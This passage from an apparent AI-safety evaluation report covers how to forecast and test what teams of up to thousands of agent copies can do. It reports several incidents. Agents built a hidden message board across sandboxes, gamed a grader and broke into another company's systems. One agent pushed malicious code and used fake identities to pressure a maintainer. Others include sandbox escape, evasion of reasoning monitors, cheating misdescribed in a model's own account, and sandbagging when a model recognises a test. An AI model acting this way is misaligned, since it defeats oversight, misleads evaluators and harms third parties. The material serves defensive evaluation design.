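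The difference could reverse the conclusion of an inability argument. Suppose an attack would take one copy 30 days, and defenders will stop it after one day. The first team can't finish in time at any size, because its output never rises above about 25 times that of one copy. The second team can finish in time with a hundred copies. In a trial with ten copies, both teams would fail by about the same margin.

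Holtman and Gunther relate the law to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Both laws describe how fast work gets done, not whether a team can have an idea that none of its members would have alone. No one has shown that large teams of agents follow the formula closely. Some limits are also sudden. During the Fermat experiments, the shared machine ran out of resources at about 100 agents, which no smooth curve fitted to smaller teams would have predicted.

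### What happens when real teams grow

Experiments with small teams of agents have found similar surprises. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measured how efficiently agents completed tasks that required them to exchange information. With ten agents, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini seemed about equally good, reaching 99.8% and 95.4% of full efficiency. With twenty, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell to 73.2% and o3-mini to 46.8%. Most models still completed more tasks in total with the larger team, so forecasts for a larger team could show efficiency falling while total output rises.

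Some apparent limits on team size may be noise. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy rises and then falls as teams grow from two agents to eight, and attributes the fall to coordination overhead. On abstract algebra questions, teams running Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.78% with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. These percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, which would make the drop from four agents to eight a difference of four questions. The same pattern appeared with another model and another form of organisation, which makes the finding more credible, but the evidence is too weak to predict the best size for teams in the hundreds.

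Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment covered a wider range, from 10 to 80 agents. One measure of coordination was the share of proposed code changes that the team merged into the game. For the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as teams grew. In teams of 80, their agents proposed 876 and 980 changes but dealt with only a few. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

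The newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, merged most of their changes even in teams of 80. An evaluator who applied a curve fitted to Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would have predicted a breakdown that did not happen. So evaluators need new small trials for every model, and a safety case can't assume that a coordination problem in one model will also limit the next.

The newer models also succeeded in different ways. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by working on different files, whereas Sonnet 5 agents shared files much more and still merged their changes. On a task where agents can't avoid changing the same files, the curve for Opus 4.8 might look much worse. A high merge rate also didn't mean a team had achieved much, since all the teams made bad games. To forecast a dangerous outcome, an evaluator has to measure progress towards it, not only how smoothly the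 team works.

The most systematic study of team size, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026), tested ten sizes from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as a library system and an online shop. The model, prompts and roles stayed the same. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens kept increasing.

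It would be easy to read this as proof that teams should have eight members, but the scaling experiment measured token cost and not how well the applications worked. The best size probably also depends on the size of the job. Suppose a job takes $W$ tokens of work, divided equally among $n$ agents, and each agent also spends about $c$ tokens on every member of the team. Tokens per agent are then

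$$\frac{W}{n}+cn,$$

which is lowest at $n=\sqrt{W/c}$. If the lowest point for one job is eight agents, it would be 80 for a job with a hundred times as much work. The applications were small. In a later comparison that Wu and colleagues ran on similar ones, a whole application usually took fewer than 13,000 tokens, while each agent in the 1,000-agent Fermat run wrote about 2 million.

Wu and colleagues also propose a remedy, a version of the lead with helpers. They compared it with two existing systems but did not test it at increasing sizes. Even if they had, a curve for web applications would not reliably predict results for cyberattacks, because Kim and colleagues found that team gains depend on the task.

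### A protocol for forecasting large teams

Small trials can still be useful if evaluators treat their extrapolations as predictions that may fail. A reasonable protocol has five steps.

1. Choose a measure that gives partial credit and tracks progress towards the dangerous result. If every small team scores zero, there is nothing to fit.
2. Run teams of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 copies, several times each. Keep the model, tools, organisation and budget per copy the same.
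3. Fit several curves that agree at small sizes but differ at large ones. At least one should keep rising, one should level off and one should fall.
4. Publish the data, the curves and the range they predict for a thousand copies before running the large team.
5. Run a thousand copies at least once, compare the result with the prediction and widen the error band for future forecasts accordingly.

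Publishing the prediction before the large run prevents the evaluator from choosing whichever curve turns out to fit. Five runs at each small size use 720 copies in total, which costs about $58,000 in output tokens at $80 per copy. One run with a thousand copies adds $80,000. The total is about $138,000, roughly a third of the $400,000 that five large runs would cost.

The *Agensh* experiments give an idea of how large the prediction errors can be. Their average pass rates were 19.31% for one agent, 20.68% for eight, 26.52% for 32 and 28.78% for 128. An evaluator who tested only one agent and eight, and assumed that each doubling of the team adds the same number of points, would have predicted 22.5% for 128 agents, more than six points too low. If the danger threshold had been 25%, they would have wrongly concluded that 128 agents were safe. The same calculation from the teams of 8 and 32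 gives 32.4%, more than three points too high.

Forecasts can also be too high if they assume that rapid early improvement will continue. *When Agents Slow Down* used Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare the solutions single agents had found after using different numbers of tokens. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. With independent attempts, using ten times as many tokens always adds 400 points, because a set of attempts ten times as large is ten times as likely to contain the best solution. All the agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the highest token counts they gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase.

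Evaluators can test their method before paying for the large run by using results from teams of up to ten to predict the result for a hundred. If that forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the band for a thousand copies should extend by at least that factor in both directions, and probably further, since one error is a poor guide to the usual size of errors. A longer record would give a firmer rule. After 19 comparable forecasts, the next error has only a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all the previous errors. There is no public series of such forecasts for teams of a thousand.

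The large run needs a graded score because a single pass-or-fail result gives little information. After one failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the team succeeds less than 95% of the time. A graded score near the middle of the predicted range supports the curve, although other curves may pass through the same point. If the score falls outside the range, the evaluator should drop the curves that missed it, and needs more large runs before concluding that the team can't do the task.

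A forecast can be more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If even a cautious curve crosses the danger threshold at a few hundred copies, the developer has reason to strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the thousand-copy trial. The evaluator still has to run that trial if every curve stays below the threshold, because all the curves might omit the same effect.

### What AISI still doesn't know

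Forecasting is difficult even with a single agent. AISI says it is an open question whether evaluators can estimate performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets, and that it is developing methods to do so. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that allow a meaningful test. To find them, it checks whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

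AISI doesn't yet know where extra compute reliably improves performance, or whether the link between human working time and token use holds outside cybersecurity and software. Results for one model also don't fully carry over to the next. Newer models usually do better overall, but they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

These questions concern how one agent's performance changes with its token budget. With a team, evaluators have to predict the effects of both the budget per copy and the number of copies. These effects may interact, since a larger team may need a larger budget per copy before coordination improves performance. Evaluators would therefore have to vary both, including at least some runs in which both are large.

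## What can make the result of a large trial wrong?

A run with a thousand copies is so expensive that an evaluator may do only one or two, and can easily mistake a fault in the set-up for a fact about the model. Faults that make a team look weaker than it is are the most dangerous for an inability argument. Faults that make it look stronger cause false alarms, and can also hide the effect of adding copies if they raise the single-copy baseline more than the team's score.

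### Overloaded machines and broken tasks

Martin reports that more than half of Anthropic's 100-agent Fermat runs on one shared machine had to stop or restart. Leaving such runs out could bias the results. A machine runs out of memory when its agents are doing a lot at once, so the remaining runs may come from the less active teams.

Agents can also cause the overload themselves. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An attacker could avoid this with an ordinary scheduling program, so the evaluator should supply one too.

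Safeguards that pass some questions to a less capable model can lower a score without anyone noticing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when these safeguards blocked prompts to Claude Fable 5, testers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal. In Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. When copies work as a team, one refused subtask can hold up every copy that needs its result.

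Sometimes the task itself is broken, and adding copies doesn't help. AISI's *Incident Report* describes cyber tests in which a misconfigured prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

An evaluator can detect most of these faults by mixing in subtasks that one copy nearly always solves. Suppose a copy working alone solves 95% of them. During the trial, the evaluator gives 100 to the team through its usual channels and another 100 to fresh copies that use the same machines but work outside the team. If the fresh copies solve only 70, the machines, tools or filters are probably at fault. If the fresh copies solve 95 but the team solves only 70, the team is losing work between assigning it and combining the results.

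To find broken tasks, evaluators should run a known solution through the whole set-up before the trial. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. The logs should also record which model answered each request and how long each agent waited.

### Copies that make the same choices

Anthropic finds that copies with the same context and harness tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of options. So a thousand copies may explore only a few approaches.

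One way to measure this is to count how many equally popular choices would give the same variety. If a share $q_i$ of the copies makes choice $i$, the effective number of choices is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

For the 30 game-building agents, 18 of which chose the same branch name, it is only 2.7 even if the other 12 all chose different names.

The same thing happened with decisions that matter more than a branch name. When Anthropic asked the agents in a swarm to each create something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects failed in similar ways. In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Repeating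 a trial with the same prompt may therefore repeat its mistakes, which also makes forecasts from single copies less reliable.

One source's mistake can also spread to many copies. In a large team, for example, one false entry in a shared database could mislead hundreds of them. Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 was still right about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

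Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds, and an attacker can create such variety deliberately. The evaluator should therefore repeat the trial with varied starting contexts, for example by giving each copy different files to read first or a different approach to try. If the score rises, the identical starts were limiting the team's performance, and the evaluator should use the higher score. The evaluator can check the logs to see whether the effective number of approaches also rose. To measure how readily copies accept each other's mistakes, the evaluator can plant a false entry in a practice run and count how many copies act on it.

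### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use, and might do badly on purpose. Recent Claude models appear to factor in being tested more often than their predecessors. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

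The 43% figure comes from transcripts of behavioural audits, and the affected choice may have been to act more carefully, so it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 underperforms in 43% of capability tests. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an evaluator doesn't know whether to adjust a score up or down.

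Other evidence is mixed. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, but that Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. In September, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no deliberate underperformance. Then, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days, used a single task and measured cheating rather than ability, but it suggests that a small cue can now change what a model does.

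Identical copies would probably react to such a cue together. Suppose a model holds back in 40% of situations. If each copy decided independently, about 600 of a thousand would still try their best, and the team might do nearly as well as if all of them had. But the copies start with the same weights and read much the same instructions. If the cue is in those instructions, all the copies may hold back in 40% of trials and try their best in the rest. A copy that notices the cue later can also tell the others. Among a thousand human contractors, someone would probably keep trying even if the others held back, but an evaluator can't count on that with copies.

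An inexpensive check is to run the known-solvable subtasks with and without signs that the model is being tested. If the scores differ, the model is reacting to those signs. Transcripts may show why, though OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to do so.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) is a stronger check. *The Elicitation Game* describes experiments on models whose developers had hidden an ability behind a password. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models in which it was most robustly hidden. Evaluators with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on the subtasks it fails and then run the whole team again. All copies use the same weights, so evaluators need to train the model only once. A large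 improvement after little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

### Graders that accept wrong results

A small flaw in a grader matters much more when a thousand copies submit work, because rare mistakes add up just as rare successes do. If the grader accepts one wrong result in a thousand, and all thousand copies fail, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one of their results. This assumes the grader's mistakes are random, and the error can be far larger if the agents learn what the grader overlooks and tell one another.

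OpenAI's agents did this in a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the grader to accept it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this effort was unnecessary. The agents had read the published grading rules, which require the intended solution, but OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the string.

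An agent's account of its work can also mislead a grader. Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first thought a grader had wrongly accused the model of cheating. But the code used different numbers from the ones Fable 5.2 had described.

Before the trial, the evaluator can test the grader with deliberately wrong submissions. If the grader rejects about 3,000 in a row, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than one in a thousand such submissions. After the trial, someone should examine every accepted result, ignoring the agents' explanations, and repeat it on a clean machine. This is practical when the trial is meant to show that the model can't do a task, because successes should be rare. For tasks with many successes, a second grader that the agents have never seen can do most of the checking.

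### Hints and leaked answers

The material given to the agents can contain part of the solution. The 1,000-agent Fermat run, for example, was given 47 proved lemmas, but even a file name or an error message can reveal the right approach. Whether this is an error depends on the safety case, since a real attacker may have the same material. Evaluators can measure how much the material helps by running small teams with and without it. If removing a hint lowers the score sharply, the evaluator has to show that an attacker would have the hint, or test the large team without it.

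Agents with internet access may find the answer instead of working it out. This happened on BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require long research on the web. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved check had flagged 3 unintended solutions by a single agent and 11 by a multi-agent system. Removing the 3 lowered the single agent's score by 0.24 percentage points, so they made up 0.24% of the questions and the 11 made up about 0.9%. The counts may not be fully comparable, because the single agent's 3 were additional cases that an earlier check had missed. Still, a team will probably find more leaked answers than a single agent, because it can search more widely and its agents can share what they find.

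The team found more leaked answers than the single agent did, but the leaks did not raise its score by more. When Anthropic blocked them and reran the team's 11 affected questions, the team still got 8 right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, the same 0.24-point drop as the single agent's. Counting all 11 as wrong would have understated the team's performance. Anthropic did not rerun the single agent's three questions, so that correction may be too large.

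The evaluator can detect leaks by searching the transcripts for each correct answer and checking where it first appeared. If it came from a web page or a stray file before any agent had worked it out, the evaluator should remove that source and run the task again in every arm of the trial.

### Separate runs that made contact

When evaluators calculate statistics from repeated runs, they assume that one run doesn't affect another. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that they have to test this assumption.

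OpenAI intended the ExploitGym agents to work alone, but the agents set up a hidden message board in a service that their sandboxes shared, and some began to divide up the work. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents were in contact in a single week. An agent had first left such a message in May, during training. One internal team noticed the activity later that month, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in July did not know what the activity meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but agents started leaving them again within days.

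In AISI's case, seven models attempted a cyber challenge in a total of 122 runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

Contact of this kind makes the number of observations smaller than it looks. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs contain about as much information as

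$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 59 failed trials that would otherwise limit a team's success rate to 5% are worth about nine, and as a rough guide the success rate could be nearly 30%.

Contact also biases comparisons by raising the baseline, which makes the benefit of teamwork look too small. If a later run builds on an earlier one, the later score partly reflects the extra time and tokens used in the earlier run.

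The affected runs are unlikely to be a random sample. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Agents looked for help when they were stuck, so contact was concentrated on the tasks where a safety case would depend most on the model failing. An evaluator who checked a random sample of runs could easily underestimate the problem.

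A simple way to check for contact between runs is to put a unique, meaningless phrase in each run's files and search every other run for it. This will miss some contact, because agents may pass on an idea without copying any text. The evaluator should therefore run the arms in random order and see whether scores rise with the starting date. Reviewers can also read the transcripts, starting with the hardest tasks, and look for knowledge that an agent could not have got from its own work.

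### Isolation, and the trial as a hazard

The copies in a team trial need to communicate, so the evaluator can't cut every connection. Each copy should have its own sandbox, and copies should communicate only through routes that the evaluator provides and records. No route should lead to another team, an earlier run, the grader or the internet. In the 1,000-agent Fermat run, every sandbox connected only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. A gateway like this gives the evaluator one place to record and stop traffic.

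Each run should also have a new gateway and new storage, since OpenAI's agents communicated through an existing service meant for another purpose. Even then, one barrier isn't enough. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as minor. OpenAI is now building its networks so that a break-in at one point alone doesn't give agents access to the internet or other internal systems.

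Tests of cyberattacks are harder to isolate because real attackers use the internet. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but it now requires evaluators to justify access each time. In many trials, evaluators could install the tools beforehand and provide a simulated network to attack.

These precautions protect other people as well as the data. To find the limit of a dangerous ability, evaluators switch off a model's safeguards, set it very hard tasks and encourage it to keep trying. In the most serious of AISI's cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI's agents, however, did break into another company's systems. A thousand-copy trial, which neither organisation was trying to run, would deliberately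 combine the same conditions on a larger scale.

Monitoring therefore has to work during the run. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That is slow for a large trial, because a thousand agents that each act every ten seconds would take 180,000 actions in that time. A better rule for such a trial is to pause all the agents automatically and let people decide whether to restart them.

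Another copy of the model under test might share its blind spots, so it shouldn't be the monitor. Anderson recommends a different model, ideally from another family. A developer's own tests may also show how likely its model is to seek contact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on unintended communication between agents.

Clearer instructions can also reduce the risk. AISI had not told its agents to stay off real targets, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The prompt should state which systems are in scope and let agents stop and report a task as broken. Every arm of the trial needs the same prompt wording, since the wording may affect the scores. The evaluator can start with ten copies, then move to a hundred and later a thousand, only if the logs from the smaller team show no attempts to get around the barriers.

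## Which configuration is enough for a safety case?

An inability argument has to cover every configuration the attacker could use, but an evaluator can search carefully, run the best designs with a thousand copies and still leave many designs untried. Evaluators therefore need a way to decide when they have tested enough.

### Why nobody can test the best possible configuration

Nobody could recognise the best possible configuration, so a safety case can't rely on testing it, even though its failure would mean that all the others would fail too. The rules for organising copies are a program, and there is no limit to the number of programs people can write. After any failed trial, someone could add a layer of deputies, change the database or split the job differently. For example, nobody could have measured what Prove2Me would add to the Fermat effort before somebody built it.

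The best design also changes with the budget. In the puzzle games Park and colleagues used, independent agents did better at small token budgets and communicating teams did better at large ones.

If $S(d)$ is the score a model reaches with design $d$, a trial gives the highest score among the tested designs, while the standard concerns the highest among all designs:

$$\max_{d\in D_{\text{tested}}}S(d)\;\le\;\sup_{d\in D_{\text{all}}}S(d).$$

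Testing more designs can raise the left side, but it can't measure the remaining gap to the right side. Failures therefore can't establish a claim of absolute inability, however many there are, although a single success refutes it.

### A claim limited by resources

A more workable claim is that no actor with at most $N$ copies, $B$ tokens, $T$ days and $E$ engineer-months can cause the harm. (An engineer-month is one engineer's work for a month.) If $D(N,B,T,E)$ is the set of designs that such an actor could both find and run, the claim is

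$$\max_{d\in D(N,B,T,E)}P(\text{harm}\mid d)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability the safety case can tolerate.

The limit on engineering matters most here. With only the other three limits, the attacker might still organise the copies in any way, and the evaluator would again face an endless list of designs. But somebody has to think of a design, build it and debug it, which takes engineering time. If a skilled team spends 24 engineer-months looking for a working design without finding one, that is evidence about what an attacker with 12 engineer-months could find.

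The token budget should cover the attacker's whole campaign, including practice runs and failed attempts. At list prices, a run like the 1,000-agent Fermat proof costs $130,000 to $310,000, so an attacker with $1 million could make at least three attempts and learn from each. An attacker with many tokens but few engineers can also have the model design and debug its own organisation, so an evaluation that simulates this attacker should let the model do that work.

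The claim should also specify the model version and whether the attacker can fine-tune the model, switch off its safeguards or combine it with other models. If the task needs laboratory equipment or chips for experiments, the claim needs a limit on those. It also needs an expiry date, because new ways of organising agents appear every month.

Even a correct claim about one actor may not be enough if there are many. If 200 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. The evaluator therefore has to account for the number of capable attackers when setting $\varepsilon$.

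### Bounding the people and bounding the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model itself might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. In both cases, evaluators replace whatever they can't test with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

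A resource-limited claim is mainly a human-bounding one. For a customer with 1,000 copies and 12 engineer-months, a red team with 2,000 copies and 24 engineer-months is a plausible stand-in, provided its members are at least as skilled. The comparison fails when the attacker can draw on everyone else's work, since no red team can stand in for all the world's AI researchers. Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements in methods, watching for them and repeating the tests as they arrive. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a new test gives a bad result.

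It is harder to bound what a team of copies would do on its own. In real use, a copy reads messages from other copies and notes that have built up over days, which a test of one copy never includes. One copy might also find an opportunity that the others missed and message them about it. The limit on engineer-months does little to constrain the copies in this case, because they do their own engineering.

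The usual remedy for a model that holds back is to fine-tune it on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, where training can remove the behavior. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on collusion, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the training may not correct it. Team tasks are so expensive that an evaluator may have even fewer than ten.

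Fine-tuning also requires someone who can demonstrate good performance or at least recognise it. A model's best strategy may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. No human has ever directed 999 copies of themselves, so human demonstrations could teach the lead a worse strategy than it would find by itself. Reinforcement learning would let the model find its own strategy, but every training attempt would require running the whole team.

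*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) draws a similar line between misuse and autonomous harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify a claim that they have elicited enough of a model's abilities to assess misuse, especially if they can fine-tune a model without safety training while the public has only monitored access. For autonomous harm, evaluators have to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that they have. A claim about what people with limited resources could do with a thousand copies is therefore much easier to defend than one about what a thousand copies might do by themselves.

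### What current standards require

Published standards for elicitation barely cover teams. The most recent is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, including AISI, from nine countries and the EU. It recommends eliciting capabilities to a level that fits the purpose of the evaluation. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and to divide their tasks into three separate sets. They explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70–80%, and report results only on the remaining 20–30%.

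The document doesn't cover tests of agents, and so doesn't cover teams, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to such tests. It refers readers to other guidance, including a protocol from METR. The percentages would be awkward for a large trial, because only two or three of ten proxy tasks would be left for the final result. The network presents them as a rule of thumb and adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

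The AI Security Institute mentions teams in the account of its elicitation checklist. The checklist covers baselines, pilot studies, prompts and tools, and requires researchers to report negative results. The institute also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers who differ in skill, subject knowledge and access to the computing power that multi-agent set-ups need. This is close to choosing $N$ for each type of actor, but the account doesn't give numbers of copies.

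The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force because, although voluntary, it offers developers of the most capable models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its section on elicitation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that reduce the risk of underelicitation and of deception by the model. Developers must match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the expected use of the model, including the software and tools around it.

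That section doesn't mention multiple agents. But a test with one copy doesn't match the expected use if a developer sells a product that runs 300 helpers, or what a likely attacker could do if they could organise a thousand copies. Other parts of the Code support this reading. Its list of possible sources of risk includes running a model in parallel and interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission names both the list and the elicitation requirement among the provisions that cover agents.

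The Code also requires enough computing power for long runs, repeat runs and "parallel execution", although that phrase may only mean running many ordinary tests at once. It suggests 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. A staged search that ends with a thousand copies would probably take longer, because engineers may need months to build and debug the set-up.

Developers' published tests use far fewer than a thousand copies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' tests with the Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons, scoring that counts a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. Both are sensible ways to use more compute, but neither requires testing copies that work as a team.

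### How many copies could each actor run?

For a **paying customer**, the main limit is money. The Fermat run cost roughly $130 to $310 per copy for a little over a day. At that rate, $10,000 pays for about 30 to 80 copies for one run, and $1 million pays for about 3,000 to 8,000. A customer who needs the team for ten days could afford about a tenth as many. The developer can also cap the number of copies per account, but this limits a customer only if the developer can detect one person using many accounts. The evaluator should try to get around the cap before relying on it.

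A **thief** who has stolen the weights faces no caps, bills or safeguards, but needs chips. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays the work of coding agents to measure how many a computer can run at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip on Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, a thousand copies would need about 18 GB300s or 700 H200s.

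The most capable closed models need more hardware per copy than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With today's top models, agents on the same chips would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent works 168 hours a week and an employee works 40, so that is about 33 million to 167 million agents, or 11 to 57 times fewer than with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the same ratio, a thousand copies of a top model would need roughly 200 to 1,000 GB300s. At an assumed $5 an hour for each chip, renting them would cost $24,000 to $120,000 a day.

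These figures may overstate what a thief needs, because the benchmark requires every agent to respond quickly. A thief who can wait could run more copies on the same chips. The thief can also use any better way of organising agents that anyone publishes later. A safety claim that holds only until a certain date doesn't cover what the thief could do after it, and the developer can no longer restrict the model. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

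The **developer** can run by far the most copies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $109 million a day. If it spent a tenth of that on one team at list prices, it could run about 35,000 to 85,000 copies, and more at its own cost. OpenAI already had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. For other companies, an evaluator can start from the estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity announced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

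| Actor | Main limit on copies | Suggested $N$ | What the red team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with $10,000 | Money and account caps | 100 | Ordinary access, plus attempts to get around the caps and safeguards |
| Customer with $1 million | Money and account caps | 1,000 for several days, or up to 8,000 for one | The same, with skilled engineers |
| Thief of the weights | Chips | 1,000 to 10,000, depending on who the thief is | No safeguards, fine-tuning and months of time |
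| Developer | The share of its computers it chooses to use | Tens of thousands or more | Everything the developer's own researchers have |

A trial with a thousand copies can represent what many customers and some thieves could run, but not what the developer could. A thousand copies is also tiny compared with what the world's chips could run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that, at the end of 2025, those chips could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The 1,000-agent Fermat team produced about 19,000 tokens a second, so even the low estimate would have been enough for about 26,000 such teams.

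Whatever $N$ the evaluator chooses will soon be out of date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, attributes the growth to both more chips and better ones. At 4.6× a year, the world's capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months. Use inside companies may grow faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled roughly every month.

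### When can an evaluator stop?

A failure shouldn't count if an attacker could quickly fix it, as with a refusal, a prompt that the harness cut short or a helper that never received its assignment. The evaluator should fix these failures and repeat the run. Once the remaining failures are all hard to fix, the evaluator can use four reasonable tests to decide whether to stop, but each can mislead.

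**The curve is flat.** The evaluator might stop once more resources hardly raise the score, for example when a tenfold increase in copies would add less than two percentage points. An evaluator applying this rule to the *Agensh* results would have stopped too early, at eight agents. Going from one agent to eight raised the average pass rate by 1.37 points, or about 1.5 points for a tenfold increase, but going from eight to 32 added another 5.84 points.

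A flat curve may also reflect poor organisation, such as a lead copy that can't hand out work any faster. A plateau for one model doesn't carry over to the next, since newer models gain more from large budgets. On TerminalBench, AISI found that scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report. The evaluator should therefore require the curve to be flat for more than one way of organising the copies, both with more copies and with more tokens per copy.

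**The hardest solvable task has stopped changing.** The evaluator can adapt AISI's check for minimum informative budgets to the hardest tasks a team of copies can solve. They double the number of copies, then double the tokens per copy, and see whether the team solves a new task after either change.

The weakness is that reach can only rise if the larger budget brings the next task within range. Suppose the longest task the team solves would take a person 20 hours, and the next one would take 200. On AISI's trend, a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Doubling the budget would not raise reach, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the team had reached its limit, because the suite had no tasks of 40 or 80 hours. Task lengths therefore need to increase in small steps, or the evaluator needs to raise the budget by much more than a factor of two.

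**An independent team can't do better.** A second group of engineers gets the same resources but doesn't see the first group's designs. If the second group's best design clearly beats the first group's, the first search was inadequate and the evaluator has to keep searching. If the second group does no better, the safety case is stronger.

The two groups can also compare what they found. Suppose one found 12 changes that improve the team's score, the other found 10, and 6 were the same. A method that biologists use to count animals estimates the total number of such changes as

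$$\frac{12\times10}{6}=20.$$

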